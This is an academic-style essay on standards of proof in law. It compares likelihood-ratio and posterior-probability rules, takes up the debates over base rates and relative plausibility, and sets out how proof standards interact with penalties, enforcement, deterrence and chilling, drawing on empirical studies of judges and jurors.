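Kaplow (2013), in *Likelihood Ratio Tests and Legal Decision Rules*, compared the main rules by rewriting each as a likelihood-ratio test, under which the court finds for the claimant whenever the ratio exceeds a fixed cutoff. If 95% of surgeons are careful, the cutoff for the 50% rule is 95 to 5, or 19. The claim then fails, because even evidence that looks bad for the surgeon has a ratio of only 6.

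The base rate does not appear in the cutoff that best balances deterrence and chilling. Kaplow therefore agrees with Demougin and Fluet that a court concerned with incentives should not decide by the posterior probability, although he rejects their cutoff of 1 wherever the law chills useful activity. He also finds it ironic that lawyers who object to base rates as unknowable or distracting often endorse the 50% rule, which cannot be applied without them.

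Base rates matter when a court decides whether to let a case go on to trial. Further proceedings cost money whether or not the defendant did anything wrong, so the expected cost depends on how many cases of each kind there are. The cutoff for continuing also varies with the evidence. In one of Kaplow's examples, a case with a ratio of 2.1 should continue because its cutoff is 1.8, while a case with a ratio of 3.7 should end because its cutoff is 5.6. The second cutoff might be higher because that case requires an expensive search of a large organisation's documents, while a single witness could settle the first.

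### Cheng's comparison of two stories

Cheng (2013), in *Reconceptualizing the Burden of Proof*, reached a similar rule while trying to explain how courts behave. He thought the 50% threshold explained their behavior badly, even though courts state it themselves. In *Brown v. Bowen* (1988), for example, a federal appeals court wrote that the claimant wins if the chance of being in the right is "greater than 0.5". Cheng proposed that jurors instead compare the claimant's story with the defendant's and choose the more probable one.

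His first example is the conjunction paradox. One driver sues another for a neck injury and must prove both that the defendant was speeding and that the crash caused the injury. Suppose each is 60% likely and the two are independent. The claimant has proved each element, but the chance that both are true is 36%, so she loses if the 50% threshold applies to the whole case. To win, she would have to show that each element is about 71% likely.

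Cheng compares her story with each alternative separately:

| Story | Probability |
|---|---|
| Speeding, and the crash caused the injury | 36% |
| Speeding, but the injury was older | 24% |
| No speeding, but the crash caused the injury | 24% |
| No speeding, and the injury was older | 16% |

Under Cheng's rule, the claimant wins because her story is one and a half times as probable as its nearest rival. This removes the paradox, but the defendant should escape liability if any of the other three stories is true, and the chance of that is 64%. A court that followed the rule would therefore decide most such cases wrongly. Cheng accepts that comparing stories one at a time is almost certainly not the best way to maximise social welfare, but he defends it as suitable for a legal system meant to settle on a single account of what happened.

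The comparison also depends on how broadly each side may define its story. The defendant is more likely to have been driving at some speed below the limit than at exactly 39 miles per hour. Cheng would let the parties combine possibilities within one legal element, such as speeding, but not across elements.

So far, the rule uses base rates, because the probability of each story depends on them. Cheng removes them by starting the two sides at odds of 1 to 1, which he considers fair once the claimant has met the burden of production. The jury then asks which story makes the evidence more probable. When the only dispute is whether a surgeon took care, this test is the same as Demougin and Fluet's.

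Cheng uses the likelihood ratio to address a puzzle that legal scholars adapted from a 1945 Massachusetts case. An oncoming bus forces a driver off a dark road. She can say only that it was blue, and the defendant runs 80% of the blue buses in town. Most people are reluctant to hold the company liable, although the probability that the bus was the company's seems to be 80%. Cheng argues that the company would have about the same market share whether its own bus or another company's caused the accident. The likelihood ratio is therefore close to 1, and the claim fails.

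He treats a second puzzle the same way. A rodeo has 1,000 spectators, of whom 501 did not pay, and the organisers sue one at random. The number of gatecrashers is equally probable whether or not this spectator paid, so it is not evidence of whether he did, and the result would be the same with 999 gatecrashers. Testimony that the spectator climbed over the wall would raise the likelihood ratio well above 1. The incentive argument supports this result. If the organisers could collect from spectators at random, buying a ticket would not lower anyone's chance of having to pay.

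Courts do accept some statistics, such as medical studies showing that people exposed to a chemical fall ill more often. Cheng's rule explains this too, because such results are much more probable if the chemical causes the disease than if it is harmless.

A well-known problem by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky shows the drawback of starting at even odds. In a city where 85% of cabs are green and 15% are blue, a witness to an accident says that the cab was blue. In tests, the witness identifies either colour correctly 80% of the time. The likelihood ratio is 80 to 20, or 4, but the probability that the cab was blue is only 41%. Under Cheng's rule, a court would find against the blue company, and he calls this weakness "base rate blindness". He thinks it leads courts to find liability far more often than they should in *res ipsa loquitur* cases, because negligence is rare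 to begin with.

### Objections to the comparison

Schachtman Law's blog post *Reinventing the Burden of Proof* objects that the defendant usually has no burden of proof and may offer no story. Suppose a patient blames a drug for an illness and relies on a weak analysis of side-effect reports. The maker has no studies showing that the drug is safe, so its lawyer only cross-examines the patient's expert and exposes the flaws in the analysis. The post argues that the probability of the maker's story is then zero and the ratio is undefined or enormous, even though the patient should clearly lose.

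The division by zero rests on a mistake, since a drug may be safe even if nobody has tested it. Cheng also says that if the defendant is silent, the jury can supply the best story available for the defence. But this does not help a defendant who has many possible stories. If the claimant's account is 30% likely and seven innocent explanations are each 10% likely, the claimant's account is likelier than any one of them and wins, despite a 70% chance that the defendant did nothing wrong. Cheng also cites very little case law for his rule, according to the blog post.

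Other scholars have kept the comparison but disagreed about the role of numbers. Sullivan (2019) describes every burden of persuasion as a comparison of likelihoods. *Evidence, Probability, and the Burden of Proof* argues that courts already compare how plausible the competing explanations are, and that this works better than mathematical probability because it matches how people naturally reason. That approach avoids calculating a base rate, but it leaves open whether a juror may find a story less plausible because surgeons are rarely careless.

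### Fairness to the people in court

The fairness argument for ignoring base rates is that courts should judge people by what they did. In Lando's example, if the court counted base rates, an honest person from the second subculture would lose even when the evidence favoured him. Counting base rates can also be unfair to claimants. If 95% of surgeons are careful, a patient whose surgeon was careless could never win, however strong the evidence against the surgeon, because of how other surgeons behave.

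Starting from even odds can also be unfair. In the 10,000 operations, about 84% of the surgeons whom the likelihood-ratio court holds liable were careful, and they pay damages so that others will take care. Richard Friedman, a scholar of evidence law, has argued that the mere fact that someone has made a claim does not justify treating it as equally likely to be true or false. Cheng answers that even starting odds are easier to defend for an ultimate issue, such as negligence, than for an individual fact, because on an ultimate issue they express a commitment to treat the parties equally.

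Ignoring base rates is much harder to defend when a decision depends on predicting what someone will do. American courts use risk scores to help decide whether to detain defendants before trial. Pollanen (2026), in *The Likelihood Ratio Wall*, calculates that if 3% of defendants would be arrested for a violent offence after release, a "high risk" label needs a likelihood ratio of about 32 to be right half the time. Published studies suggest that current tools reach about 2 to 6, so only about 6% to 16% of the labels would be correct. A judge who ignored the base rate and started from even odds would greatly overestimate the danger.

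Leaving out group statistics does not always remove differences between groups either. Pollanen shows that if the police watch one community more closely, its members collect more arrests and other recorded risk factors even if they would not reoffend. In his model, a high risk score is then weaker evidence that someone from that community will reoffend, although violence is equally common in both communities. A court that gave the score the same weight for everyone would make more mistakes about people from the more closely watched community.

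### What would settle the disagreement

How much a court gains by ignoring base rates depends on why people are careful. If conscience alone would keep 95% of surgeons careful, a court that uses the likelihood-ratio rule deters nobody and reaches 385 more wrong verdicts per 10,000 operations than a court that counts base rates. If surgeons are careful only because they fear liability, counting base rates could reduce the careful share to about 86%. There would then be about 1,143 accidents instead of 1,050, but about 286 wrong verdicts instead of 485. Even with complete information about behaviour, someone would have to decide whether preventing 93 accidents is worth about 200 more wrong verdicts.

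The choice also depends on how judges and jurors treat base rates in practice. If they tend to overlook base rates, telling them to decide what is "more likely than not" may already produce something close to the likelihood-ratio rule. If they rely on their own impressions of how surgeons behave, the same instruction will produce a version of the 50% rule, perhaps with inaccurate base rates. Experiments that change the base rate while keeping the rest of the evidence the same can help distinguish these possibilities.

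## Whether to change the standard, the penalty or the level of enforcement

In the dispute over base rates, the penalty and the flow of cases are treated as fixed, but a legislature can change those too. In Kaplow's model, the expected sanction is π × *p* × *s*, where π is the probability that the authorities examine an act, *p* is the probability that they then impose a sanction, and *s* is the penalty. A government can therefore raise or lower deterrence by changing how many acts the authorities examine, the standard of proof or the penalty. The best standard of proof depends on what else the government can change, and at what cost.

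### Saving on enforcement

If the expected fine for speeding is larger than the harm speeding does, even a driver with a good reason to hurry will slow down. Courts could correct this by demanding stronger evidence. Lando argues that courts should instead keep the preponderance standard and the police should patrol less, because patrols cost money.

Suppose the police check 10% of cars and the fine is 1,000. Under preponderance, courts penalise 80% of the speeding drivers whom the police check and 20% of the checked drivers who weren't speeding. Speeding then adds 0.1 × (0.8 − 0.2) × 1,000 = 60 to a driver's expected fines. If the right increase is 48, courts could raise the standard of proof until the gap between the two rates shrinks from 60 percentage points to 48. But the police could achieve the same increase under preponderance by checking 8% of cars, which would save about a fifth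 of the patrols.

The argument holds only if, as Lando usually assumes, people are risk-neutral and penalties and litigation cost society nothing. It also requires an enforcement budget that can be cut, and there is none when injured patients bring the cases. Kaplow points out that a legislature can still influence private suits through court fees, subsidies and the rules on damages. In the earlier example where surgeons spent up to 130 on care worth only 100, reducing damages from 1,000 to about 770 would solve the problem without a stricter standard, but injured patients would then recover less than they lost. Fluet's stricter cutoff keeps full damages but awards them less often.

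In Kaplow's formal model of patrols, a government that has chosen its enforcement well will always leave undeterred some acts that do more harm than good, because further patrols cost money and chill harmless acts. Too much deterrence therefore suggests that the government is spending too much on enforcement, which supports Lando's advice. But Lando leaves out chilling, which gives a stricter standard of proof an advantage that fewer patrols lack.

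### A laxer standard or more enforcement

Kaplow treats a laxer standard of proof and more enforcement as substitutes. More enforcement brings in additional cases with both strong and weak evidence, while a laxer standard adds liability only in cases where the evidence was previously too weak, and a larger share of those cases involve harmless acts.

The table shows three ways to raise the expected penalty for harmful acts from 50 to 60. Under the strict standard, courts penalise 50% of the harmful acts that the authorities examine and 5% of the harmless ones. Under the lax standard, the figures are 60% and 9%.

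| Policy | Share examined | Standard | Penalty | Expected penalty, harmful act | Expected penalty, harmless act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10% | Strict | 1,000 | 50 | 5 |
| More enforcement | 12% | Strict | 1,000 | 60 | 6 |
| Laxer standard | 10% | Lax | 1,000 | 60 | 9 |
| Higher penalty | 10% | Strict | 1,200 | 60 | 6 |

The laxer standard costs nothing to enforce but adds 4 to the expected penalty for harmless acts, whereas more enforcement adds only 1. With the symbols of Kaplow's earlier condition, and π′ for the rise in the share examined per unit of spending, the best mix satisfies

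γ × (*p*₀′ − *p*₀/*p*₁) × *f*₀(*b*₀) × *b*₀ = 1 / (π′ × *p*₁ × *s*)

The bracket is the extra burden that a laxer standard places on harmless acts, per unit of deterrence. In the table it is 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3. The left side is the value of the useful activity that this burden chills, and the right side is the cost of getting the same deterrence through enforcement. The cheaper enforcement is, therefore, the stricter the optimal standard.

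The same comparison applies to a government that wants less deterrence. Starting from the third row, cutting enforcement by a sixth lowers the two expected penalties to 50 and 7.5, while tightening the standard lowers them to 50 and 5. Lando's advice is right if the savings on patrols are worth more than the additional harmless activity that a stricter standard would allow.

Kaplow's comparison assumes that extra patrols catch harmful and harmless acts in the same proportions as existing ones. If the police already patrol the worst roads, new patrols will cover better ones and stop a higher share of innocent drivers, which narrows the advantage of extra enforcement. Buying more precise radar, by contrast, makes the evidence more accurate and can reduce both kinds of error.

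### Raising the penalty

A higher penalty (the last row of the table) deters as much as extra patrols and costs nothing. The economist Gary Becker argued in 1968 that governments could therefore raise penalties and save on enforcement. If a government examines half as many people and doubles the penalty, every expected penalty stays the same, including the one for harmless acts, so the argument holds even when courts make mistakes.

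Kaplow adds that a government should raise the penalty and the standard together. Moving from the third row to the fourth keeps deterrence at 60 but lowers the expected penalty for harmless acts from 9 to 6. The risk of punishing innocent people is therefore a reason for heavier penalties. Kaplow does not conclude that penalties should be as heavy as possible, because other considerations may favour moderation.

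A penalty twice as large may do more than twice the harm to an innocent person. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (2026) analyses this in a model of audits that deter people from gaming a classification system. If the harm of a false accusation grows with the square of the penalty, doubling the penalty and halving the audits produces half as many false accusations, each four times as harmful, so the total harm doubles. A private firm that ignores this harm will choose the heaviest penalty and the fewest audits, although a moderate penalty may be best for society. In this version of the model, larger gains from cheating call for more audits but do not change the best penalty.

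Heavy penalties can also make the evidence worse. *Crime Aggregation, Deterrence, and Witness Credibility* (Pei and Strulovici, 2020) models a potential offender, such as an employer who might abuse two employees. Each employee can report abuse but risks retaliation, especially if the court acquits. The court convicts if it is sufficiently likely that the employer committed at least one offence.

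If the penalty is severe, an employer with two employees avoids abusing more than one, because two accusations may lead to conviction but one will not. An abused employee therefore expects to be the only accuser and has less reason to speak up. Reports become uninformative and abuse becomes common. A moderate penalty can reduce the number of employers who offend, although those who do may commit more offences. But severe penalties deter well if the court judges each accusation separately.

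Kuvalekar, Ramos and Schneider (2022), in *The Wrong Kind of Information*, studied a legislature that can change only the maximum penalty. A doctor may have a test result that weighs against a risky treatment and a physical examination that supports it. If the treatment fails, the court sees only the test result. A high maximum penalty leads conscientious doctors to follow the test even when the examination is the better guide, while a low one does not deter reckless doctors. A more precise test can make decisions worse, because treatments given despite an unfavorable result fail more often, exposing doctors to punishment more often.

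People may respond weakly to larger fines. Gauriot and Wisniewska (2026), in *Sanctions, Evasion, and Deterrence*, studied a large increase in penalties for speeding in Queensland, Australia. Reoffending fell only slightly among drivers who faced higher fines alone, but by 4.6 percentage points among those who also received additional penalty points. The extra points also led more people to name someone else as the driver. In theory, a higher penalty may also fail to reduce violations if it leads the authorities to change how they monitor people. *Data-Driven Monitoring and Deterrence in a Changing Environment* (2024) considers authorities that cannot commit to a monitoring policy in advance. A higher penalty reliably reduces violations if they make the best use of their data, but not necessarily otherwise.

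### Varying the penalty with the strength of the evidence

Lando sees no reason for courts to impose a smaller penalty on weak evidence than on strong evidence if only deterrence matters. Whenever the likelihood ratio is above 1, a larger penalty strengthens the incentive to obey, so the penalty should be as large as possible. In the surgical example, full damages of 1,000 on bad or mixed evidence make surgeons spend up to 130 on care. Halving the damages on mixed evidence lowers that limit to 115.

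Chilling alone does not justify graduated penalties if people are risk-neutral. For any given burden on careful surgeons, deterrence is greatest when courts impose the full penalty only in cases with the strongest evidence. A court worried about chilling should therefore raise the standard of proof rather than reduce the penalty when evidence is weak.

The answer changes if the harm from a mistaken penalty grows with the square of the penalty. The best penalty is then proportional to the likelihood ratio minus 1. The ratio is 6 for bad evidence and 2 for mixed evidence, so damages should be five times as large on bad evidence as on mixed evidence (6 − 1 = 5, compared with 2 − 1 = 1). The table compares three schemes that all make surgeons spend up to 100 on care.

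| Scheme | Damages on bad evidence | Damages on mixed evidence | Harm from mistaken awards (equal damages = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal damages | 769 | 769 | 100 |
| Graduated damages | 943 | 189 | 64 |
| Bad evidence only | 1,000 | 0 | 68 |

Graduated damages do the least harm, but a stricter standard with a single award does nearly as well and is simpler to apply.

### Patrols, inspections and investigations

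The best combination also depends on how cases reach the authorities. Police patrols, which Kaplow calls monitoring, and restaurant inspections, which he calls auditing, both examine harmless as well as harmful conduct. A patrol costs about the same whether officers see one violation or five, but inspections cost more when there are more restaurants. A lower standard of proof therefore saves money on inspections, because it discourages some people from opening restaurants.

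Chilling can even be beneficial under auditing. Suppose an inspection costs 1,000 and inspectors visit one restaurant in ten each year. A restaurant that benefits its owner by only 80 a year is not worth its expected inspection cost of 100, even if its kitchen is clean. For the same reason, raising the penalty and the standard together may no longer be beneficial, since the additional harmless activity requires more inspections.

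Lando uses murder to show where the incentive argument for preponderance fails. A murder investigation starts only after a death, so if a man decides not to kill his neighbour, nobody investigates and no court can wrongly convict him of that murder. A court might wrongly convict him of another murder, but he runs that risk whether or not he kills his neighbour. The risk therefore does not affect his decision, provided that two punishments are twice as bad as one.

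The would-be murderer is in the same position as a firm that can avoid a predatory pricing suit by not cutting its prices. A laxer standard always strengthens deterrence, even below a likelihood ratio of 1. Lando mentions one exception from earlier work but considers it contrived. In that example, a man thinks that someone else may kill the same victim and that he himself will get the blame.

Kaplow extends the analysis to innocent people whom the police mistake for the offender, such as someone who drives a van at night near the scene of a burglary. Preventing a burglary also avoids the cost of an investigation and the risk that it leads to the wrong person. Both benefits favour a laxer standard, other things being equal. But burglary and speeding also differ in the evidence and in the kinds of harmless conduct at risk, so Kaplow does not conclude that every offence the police investigate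 needs weaker proof.

### How a stricter standard can produce more mistakes

In the earlier example of 1,000 cases about harmless acts, a stricter standard cut the error rate from 10% to 8%, but mistaken findings rose from 100 to 120 because the number of cases grew to 1,500.

For small changes, Kaplow shows that a stricter standard increases the number of mistaken findings when

*b*₀ × *f*₀(*b*₀) > 1 − *F*₀(*b*₀)

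This means that a 1% fall in the expected penalty increases the number of harmless acts by more than 1%. In the example, the courts now wrongly penalise about 80 of the original 1,000 people, down from 100. The other 40 mistakes fall on newcomers who chose to act despite the risk. Someone who regards each wrong verdict as an injustice may still object to the 20 additional mistakes, but nobody in either group has worse prospects than before.

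When harms trigger investigations, a stricter standard of proof can leave innocent people worse off. Suppose there are 1,000 burglaries, the police charge an innocent person in 5% of them, and courts convict 10% of the innocent people charged. That makes five wrongful convictions. If a stricter standard lowers the conviction rate for innocent defendants to 8% but burglaries rise to 1,500, the police charge 75 innocent people and courts convict six. More innocent people are also burgled. Kaplow thinks this outcome is most plausible when the standard is already fairly high, but he has no data on how often it occurs.

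### Costly punishment and the number of lawsuits

Posner defended the strict criminal standard partly because prison is expensive, and Lando concludes that costly penalties call for stronger proof. Kaplow replies that a stricter standard may increase the number of prisoners if more people commit crimes as a result. If 1,000 people commit a crime and 60% go to prison, there are 600 prisoners. If a stricter standard lowers that share to 50% but the number of offenders rises to 1,300, there are 650.

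The two conclusions apply to different settings. Lando starts from a likelihood ratio of 1, where people who obey the law also face penalties. Tightening the standard slightly from there hardly affects behaviour, so the number of penalties falls. In Kaplow's setting, people can avoid the risk of a penalty by not acting, and even a small change in the standard can affect how many people act.

Lawsuits raise a similar problem because the standard of proof affects whether people sue. Suppose a patient would gain 1,000 by winning a claim against a surgeon, and suing costs 300. A patient with a 40% chance of winning will sue. If a stricter standard lowers that chance to 25%, the patient will not sue, and the surgeon's risk of paying falls to zero rather than to 25%. Kaplow concludes that private enforcement magnifies the effects of the standard on both deterrence and chilling. Public enforcement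 can have the same effect if prosecutors whose careers depend on their success rate drop weaker cases.

A drop in suits per accident may not reduce the total number of suits, because weaker deterrence may lead to more accidents. Claimants may also spend more on the cases they still bring. Campos, Cotton and Li (2015) found a related effect at an earlier stage of litigation, when a judge decides whether a complaint is plausible enough to proceed. In their model, a stricter plausibility requirement tends to increase illegal activity and can make litigation more expensive overall. The U.S. Supreme Court had tightened this requirement in 2007 and 2009, arguing that doing so would reduce the cost of litigation.

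Court records are also hard to interpret because claimants choose which cases to bring. Kaplow imagines claimants who can predict every verdict perfectly and drop every case they would lose. Defendants would then lose every trial, so the courts would appear to penalise every innocent defendant, although each person would face the same risk of liability as if claimants had brought the losing cases too.

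## How judges and juries apply the standard, and how people respond to it

In each of these models, the standard of proof is a cutoff that lawmakers choose and courts then apply. Ronald Allen and Alex Stein deny that courts work this way. In *Evidence, Probability, and the Burden of Proof*, they defend the theory of relative plausibility, which holds that judges and jurors compare the two sides' accounts of events instead of calculating probabilities. If this theory is right, judges and jurors do not consciously use any of the cutoffs that Kaplow, Lando, or Demougin and Fluet recommend.

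### Choosing the better explanation

Suppose a patient claims that her surgeon damaged a nerve by cutting carelessly, and the surgeon replies that the nerve was in an unusual place. According to Allen and Stein, jurors compare how much of the evidence each story accounts for, whether its parts fit together, whether it gives a clear cause, and how simple it is. They have no formula for combining these qualities. Jurors may also construct a story of their own. Once they settle on the best explanation, they set the other stories aside.

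Allen and Stein argue, in part, that people already reason by comparing plausible accounts of what happened. They cite *Old Chief v. United States* (1997), in which a man accused of illegally possessing a gun offered to admit an earlier conviction so that the jury would not hear the details. The U.S. Supreme Court held that the trial court should have accepted his offer, but treated the case as an exception. It said that prosecutors may normally present their evidence as a continuous narrative because "a syllogism is not a story". Allen and Stein also cite research by Shari Seidman Diamond and colleagues on jury deliberations in 50 civil cases, in which jurors tried to build plausible accounts and compared them.

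Jurors also lack the numbers they would need for a calculation. A witness who sweats may be lying, nervous or ill, and one with a steady gaze may be honest or practiced at deceiving people. Nobody knows how often witnesses who show a given combination of signs are telling the truth.

Allen and Stein also argue that evidence about the particular event is sensitive to the truth, unlike general frequencies. If the surgeon had been careful, the operating notes would probably look different, but the share of careless surgeons would be the same. This is a good reason to prefer the notes but not an objection to using probability, because the likelihood ratio reflects the same difference, as in Cheng's treatment of the blue bus.

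One of Allen and Stein's examples against probability is also mistaken. A passer-by testifies that the defendant drove through a red light, and a doctor and the claimant testify about the claimant's injuries. Allen and Stein multiply the chances that each is truthful, 80%, 80% and 70%, and get 45%, which seems to defeat a strong claim. But this is the chance that all three are truthful, not the chance that the claim is true. Suppose the doctor and the claimant are independent witnesses to the same injury, and the chance of that injury was 50% before they testified. Their agreement raises it to about 90%. Multiplying by 80% for the red light gives the claim about a 72% chance of being true, leaving aside the defendant's denials.

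### Objections to relative plausibility

A 2025 Schachtman Law blog post, *The Relative Implausibility of Relative Plausibility*, made the same objection to this theory as to Cheng's, that defendants may win without offering any story. For example, Jack Weinstein, the judge who put a number on reasonable doubt in *Fatico*, ended claims over Agent Orange, a herbicide used in the Vietnam War, before trial. He found the evidence that it had caused the claimants' illnesses too weak, without asking whether the makers had a better explanation. In Pennsylvania, a claim fails if the claimant's own experts contradict each other on an essential point, however poor the defence is. Allen and Stein wrote that defendants almost never simply deny the claim, but Schachtman Law points out that they gave no data.

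According to Pardo (2026) in *Legal Epistemology and Legal Proof*, judges deciding whether a case may go to a jury ask whether a reasonable jury could find the claimant's explanation better than the alternatives. Missing evidence for an important part of the explanation counts against it. The Agent Orange decision fits this description fairly well, because the claimants' explanation lacked good evidence of causation.

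The blog post's numerical example is harder to answer. If the claimant's story is 40% likely and the defendant's is 30% likely, the claimant has the better story but should lose, because the claim is probably false. Pardo says preponderance requires the better or best of the available explanations, which suggests that the claimant wins. Allen and Stein also require the evidence to show that rival stories are improbable, and they let the burden of persuasion decide when no story wins by a wide margin. The defendant might win under their approach, but it requires the claimant to do more than offer the better story.

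In *How plausible is the relative plausibility theory of proof?*, Ho (2019) had already questioned whether proof is comparative. This was one of twenty commentaries on *Relative Plausibility and its Critics* (Pardo and Allen, 2018), which presented relative plausibility as a better explanation of legal proof than probability. Schwartz and Sober replied that the relative plausibility theory does not avoid the conjunction paradox. In *Common problems of plausibility and probabilism*, Wittlin agreed and added that neither theory has an objective way to measure the strength of evidence, but she did not think either problem seriously threatened accuracy.

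Other critics see no need to choose between the theories. Gelbach (2019), in *It's all relative*, finds relative plausibility an attractive description of fact-finding but considers it compatible with probability. Lazic (2026), in *Relative Plausibility versus Probabilism*, compares the dispute to confusing a task with a method for doing it. A computer can sort numbers by different procedures, and a flaw in one does not show that the computer is doing something other than sorting. Similarly, jurors may compare explanations, and probability may be one way to make the comparison consistent.

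Lazic relies on a theorem by the physicist Richard Cox. If ratings of plausibility meet certain requirements, such as not depending on the order in which someone considers the evidence, one can rescale them to follow the rules of probability. The ratio of two stories' rescaled ratings is then their posterior odds. A simpler story can start with higher odds, so a juror can prefer a single murderer to six unconnected people acting together even if the evidence fits both stories equally well.

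This reconciliation does not support the 40% claim, because the odds of 4 to 3 in the claimant's favour compare only the two stories and leave out the remaining 30%, which covers every other possibility. Lazic also describes how jurors should reason if they want to be consistent, rather than how they actually reason. Simon (2019), in *Thin empirics*, agrees that relative plausibility is probably the best account of how they actually reason, but objects that Allen and Pardo offer no testable hypotheses or data.

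### The attack on Kaplow's proposal

Allen and Stein think Kaplow's optimal thresholds would require an impossible amount of information. Trespass, for example, can mean walking across a field, parking there with a lover, or dumping waste, and the waste can be clean soil or poison. A legislature would need a threshold for each. People would then change their behaviour to exploit the thresholds, as taxpayers do when different rules apply to similar income, and the legislature would have to start again.

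This is a strong objection to setting a separate threshold for every kind of conduct. It is weaker against setting thresholds for a few broad categories, as courts already do when they require clear and convincing evidence. Kaplow replies that the 50% rule needs nearly as much information, but this does not answer Allen and Stein, who deny that courts calculate a posterior probability at all.

They also accuse Kaplow of ignoring base rates. Using the example of a medical test for a rare disease, they argue that courts, like doctors, must use the posterior probability. But the standard of proof may affect how much care a surgeon takes, while a doctor's choice of cutoff does not affect whether the patient is ill.

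Allen and Stein's more original objection draws on substantive law, the rules that define what is unlawful. In a negligence case against a surgeon, courts already decide whether a precaution was worthwhile given what the surgeon knew before the operation. Criminal law usually requires that people were aware of what they were doing, so they can avoid punishment by acting on what they know. Allen and Stein argue that because these rules already balance harm against benefit, the standard of proof only has to help courts apply them accurately.

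These rules protect a careful surgeon only if the court recognises that the surgeon was careful. In the earlier example of 1,000 operations, 45 careful surgeons lost under preponderance although they had done what the law required. The chilling effect Kaplow describes comes from the prospect of such mistakes, and a better definition of negligence would not remove it. Allen and Stein are more convincing about contracts. Businesses can agree in advance what evidence will prove a breach, so the ordinary standard is a default they can replace.

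Allen and Stein also reject Kaplow's claim that a stricter standard can lead to more wrongful convictions. They argue that if more innocent people stood trial, the prior probability of guilt would fall and convictions would become harder to obtain. But this would happen only if jurors noticed the change and adjusted for it, which would require reasoning from frequencies, something they say plays little part in most trials.

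### What fact-finders do with the standard

Schweizer compared what Swiss judges say about the standard with how they decide. In an online survey, 76 judges and 84 judicial clerks from Berne and Zurich read about a disputed loan of 20,000 francs. The loan had no written contract, but there was a matching bank deposit and a witness who had heard about it. Participants decided the case and used a slider to show how strongly they believed the claimant. Schweizer gave the same case to 247 members of the German public. He used the answers to estimate the degree of belief at which a participant was as likely to grant the claim as to reject it.

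| Method | Participants | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Asking what "full conviction" requires | 160 judges and clerks | 91% (median) |
| Estimating from decisions about the loan | 156 judges and clerks, 227 members of the public | 63% |
| Calculating from their views of the two errors | 47 judges, clerks and conciliation officers | 51% |

Judges and clerks did not differ significantly from the public in how readily they granted the claim at a given degree of belief. The 63% estimate is close to Zamir and Ritov's 70% for Israeli lawyers, although the two countries' official standards differ greatly. Schweizer suggests that people may have an intuitive threshold that the official standard hardly changes. If so, rewording the standard would have little effect on deterrence or chilling.

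But the threshold varied with the type of claim, rising to an estimated 86% when the alleged borrower sued for a declaration that he owed nothing. Schweizer had no convincing explanation for the difference. Very few participants granted that claim, so the estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from about 72% to 100%. Participants who were more averse to losses also needed a stronger belief before ordering payment. All of these results come from one dispute about a loan, in which participants did not have to judge whether anyone had taken care.

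Engel (2008), in *Preponderance of the Evidence versus Intime Conviction*, reports three laboratory studies that he ran with Andreas Glöckner, with 238 participants in total. In two of them, they gave two groups the same evidence against a defendant but different instructions. One group could convict only if guilt was beyond a reasonable doubt, and the other had to decide by the preponderance of the evidence.

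With one exception, participants convicted only if they thought guilt was more than 50% likely. Some acquitted even though they put the probability above 50%, but only under the stricter instruction. The wording therefore affected decisions, though some participants still convicted at what Engel calls a disturbingly low probability of guilt. Despite the title of his paper, the experiments did not test the French standard of personal conviction, so they do not show whether that standard differs from preponderance in practice, as Demougin and Fluet's explanation of civil-law courts assumes it does.

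The two sets of results are compatible. Schweizer compared his Swiss estimate with one from another country, where the participants, their training and the details of the case also differed. Engel changed the instruction while keeping the evidence the same, which is a better test of whether wording matters. But he compared the least and most demanding standards of proof in American law, and smaller changes in wording may have less effect.

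People also attach very different numbers to the same words. In studies that Engel reviews, estimates of the certainty needed for proof beyond a reasonable doubt ranged from 51% to 91%, and in a later study from 30% to 100%. Dorothy Kagehiro and Clark Stanton found in 1985 that mock jurors in civil cases responded as intended when the standard was a percentage, but not when they heard only the usual legal definitions. This supports Kaplow's suggestion to test how people apply a wording before adopting it. It also suggests that numerical instructions might work better, although courts resist them.

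A threshold is also hard to measure because people's view of the evidence changes as they reach a verdict. Engel describes an experiment by Dan Simon in which participants rated pieces of evidence on a scale from −5 to +5, first in unrelated short stories and then as part of a mock criminal trial. Among those who convicted, the average rating of the evidence for innocence fell from 1.18 to −0.94. Among those who acquitted, the average rating of the evidence for guilt fell from 1.02 to 0.02.

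In what psychologists call a coherence shift, people give more weight to evidence that fits the conclusion they are forming and less to evidence that conflicts with it. A judge who at first found a claim 55% likely might report 80% after deciding to grant it. Schweizer varied whether participants stated their belief before or after their verdict and found no difference, but the shift may happen before they answer either question. His 63% is best understood as the confidence that accompanies a decision, not as a cutoff that people apply to evidence they have already weighed.

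Coherence shifts also create a problem for the economic models. Demougin and Fluet's rule requires the court to judge how probable the evidence is under each account before reaching a verdict. If jurors inflate the ratio of these probabilities once they favour one side, jurors told to require a ratio of 3 may in practice accept much weaker evidence. None of these experiments varied the base rate while keeping the other evidence fixed, so they do not show whether fact-finders use posterior probabilities or likelihood ratios.

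### Whether mistakes weaken deterrence

In all the incentive models, people respond to the risk of a mistaken verdict. Matteo Rizzolli and Luca Stanca (2012), in *Judicial Errors and Crime Deterrence*, tested this assumption in a laboratory experiment where participants could steal money from each other. They varied the chance that a thief would escape punishment and the chance that an honest person would be punished. Both kinds of error weakened deterrence, and punishing the innocent weakened it more.

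This supports the claim by Lando and by Demougin and Fluet that mistaken liability makes obeying the law less rewarding, but it also suggests a change to their rule. If a rise in the risk of mistaken liability reduces deterrence 1.5 times as much as an equal rise in the risk of mistaken exoneration, deterrence is greatest when the court requires a likelihood ratio of 1.5, rather than the 1 in their rule. However, the experiment set the two error rates directly, whereas under a real standard, lowering one raises the other, and people have to guess both. It also did not measure chilling, because the participants had no useful but risky activity to give up.

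### Whether liability drives doctors away

Most evidence of chilling concerns defensive medicine, treatment decisions doctors make mainly to avoid being sued. David Studdert and colleagues surveyed doctors in six specialties in Pennsylvania for *Defensive Medicine Among High-Risk Specialist Physicians in a Volatile Malpractice Environment* (2005). Of the 824 who replied, 93% reported practising defensively. Many ordered unnecessary tests or scans, and 42% had restricted their practice in the previous three years, for example by giving up procedures prone to complications or avoiding patients with complex problems.

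The unnecessary tests resemble the excessive precautions in Fluet's model. Turning patients away is an example of chilling, which Kaplow emphasises and Demougin and Fluet leave out, so the survey somewhat supports Kaplow's view that chilling matters in medicine. But doctors who are angry about lawsuits may exaggerate, and those in the survey were also worried about the cost of insurance. The standard of proof did not vary, so the survey can't show how many of them would have kept their patients under a stricter standard.

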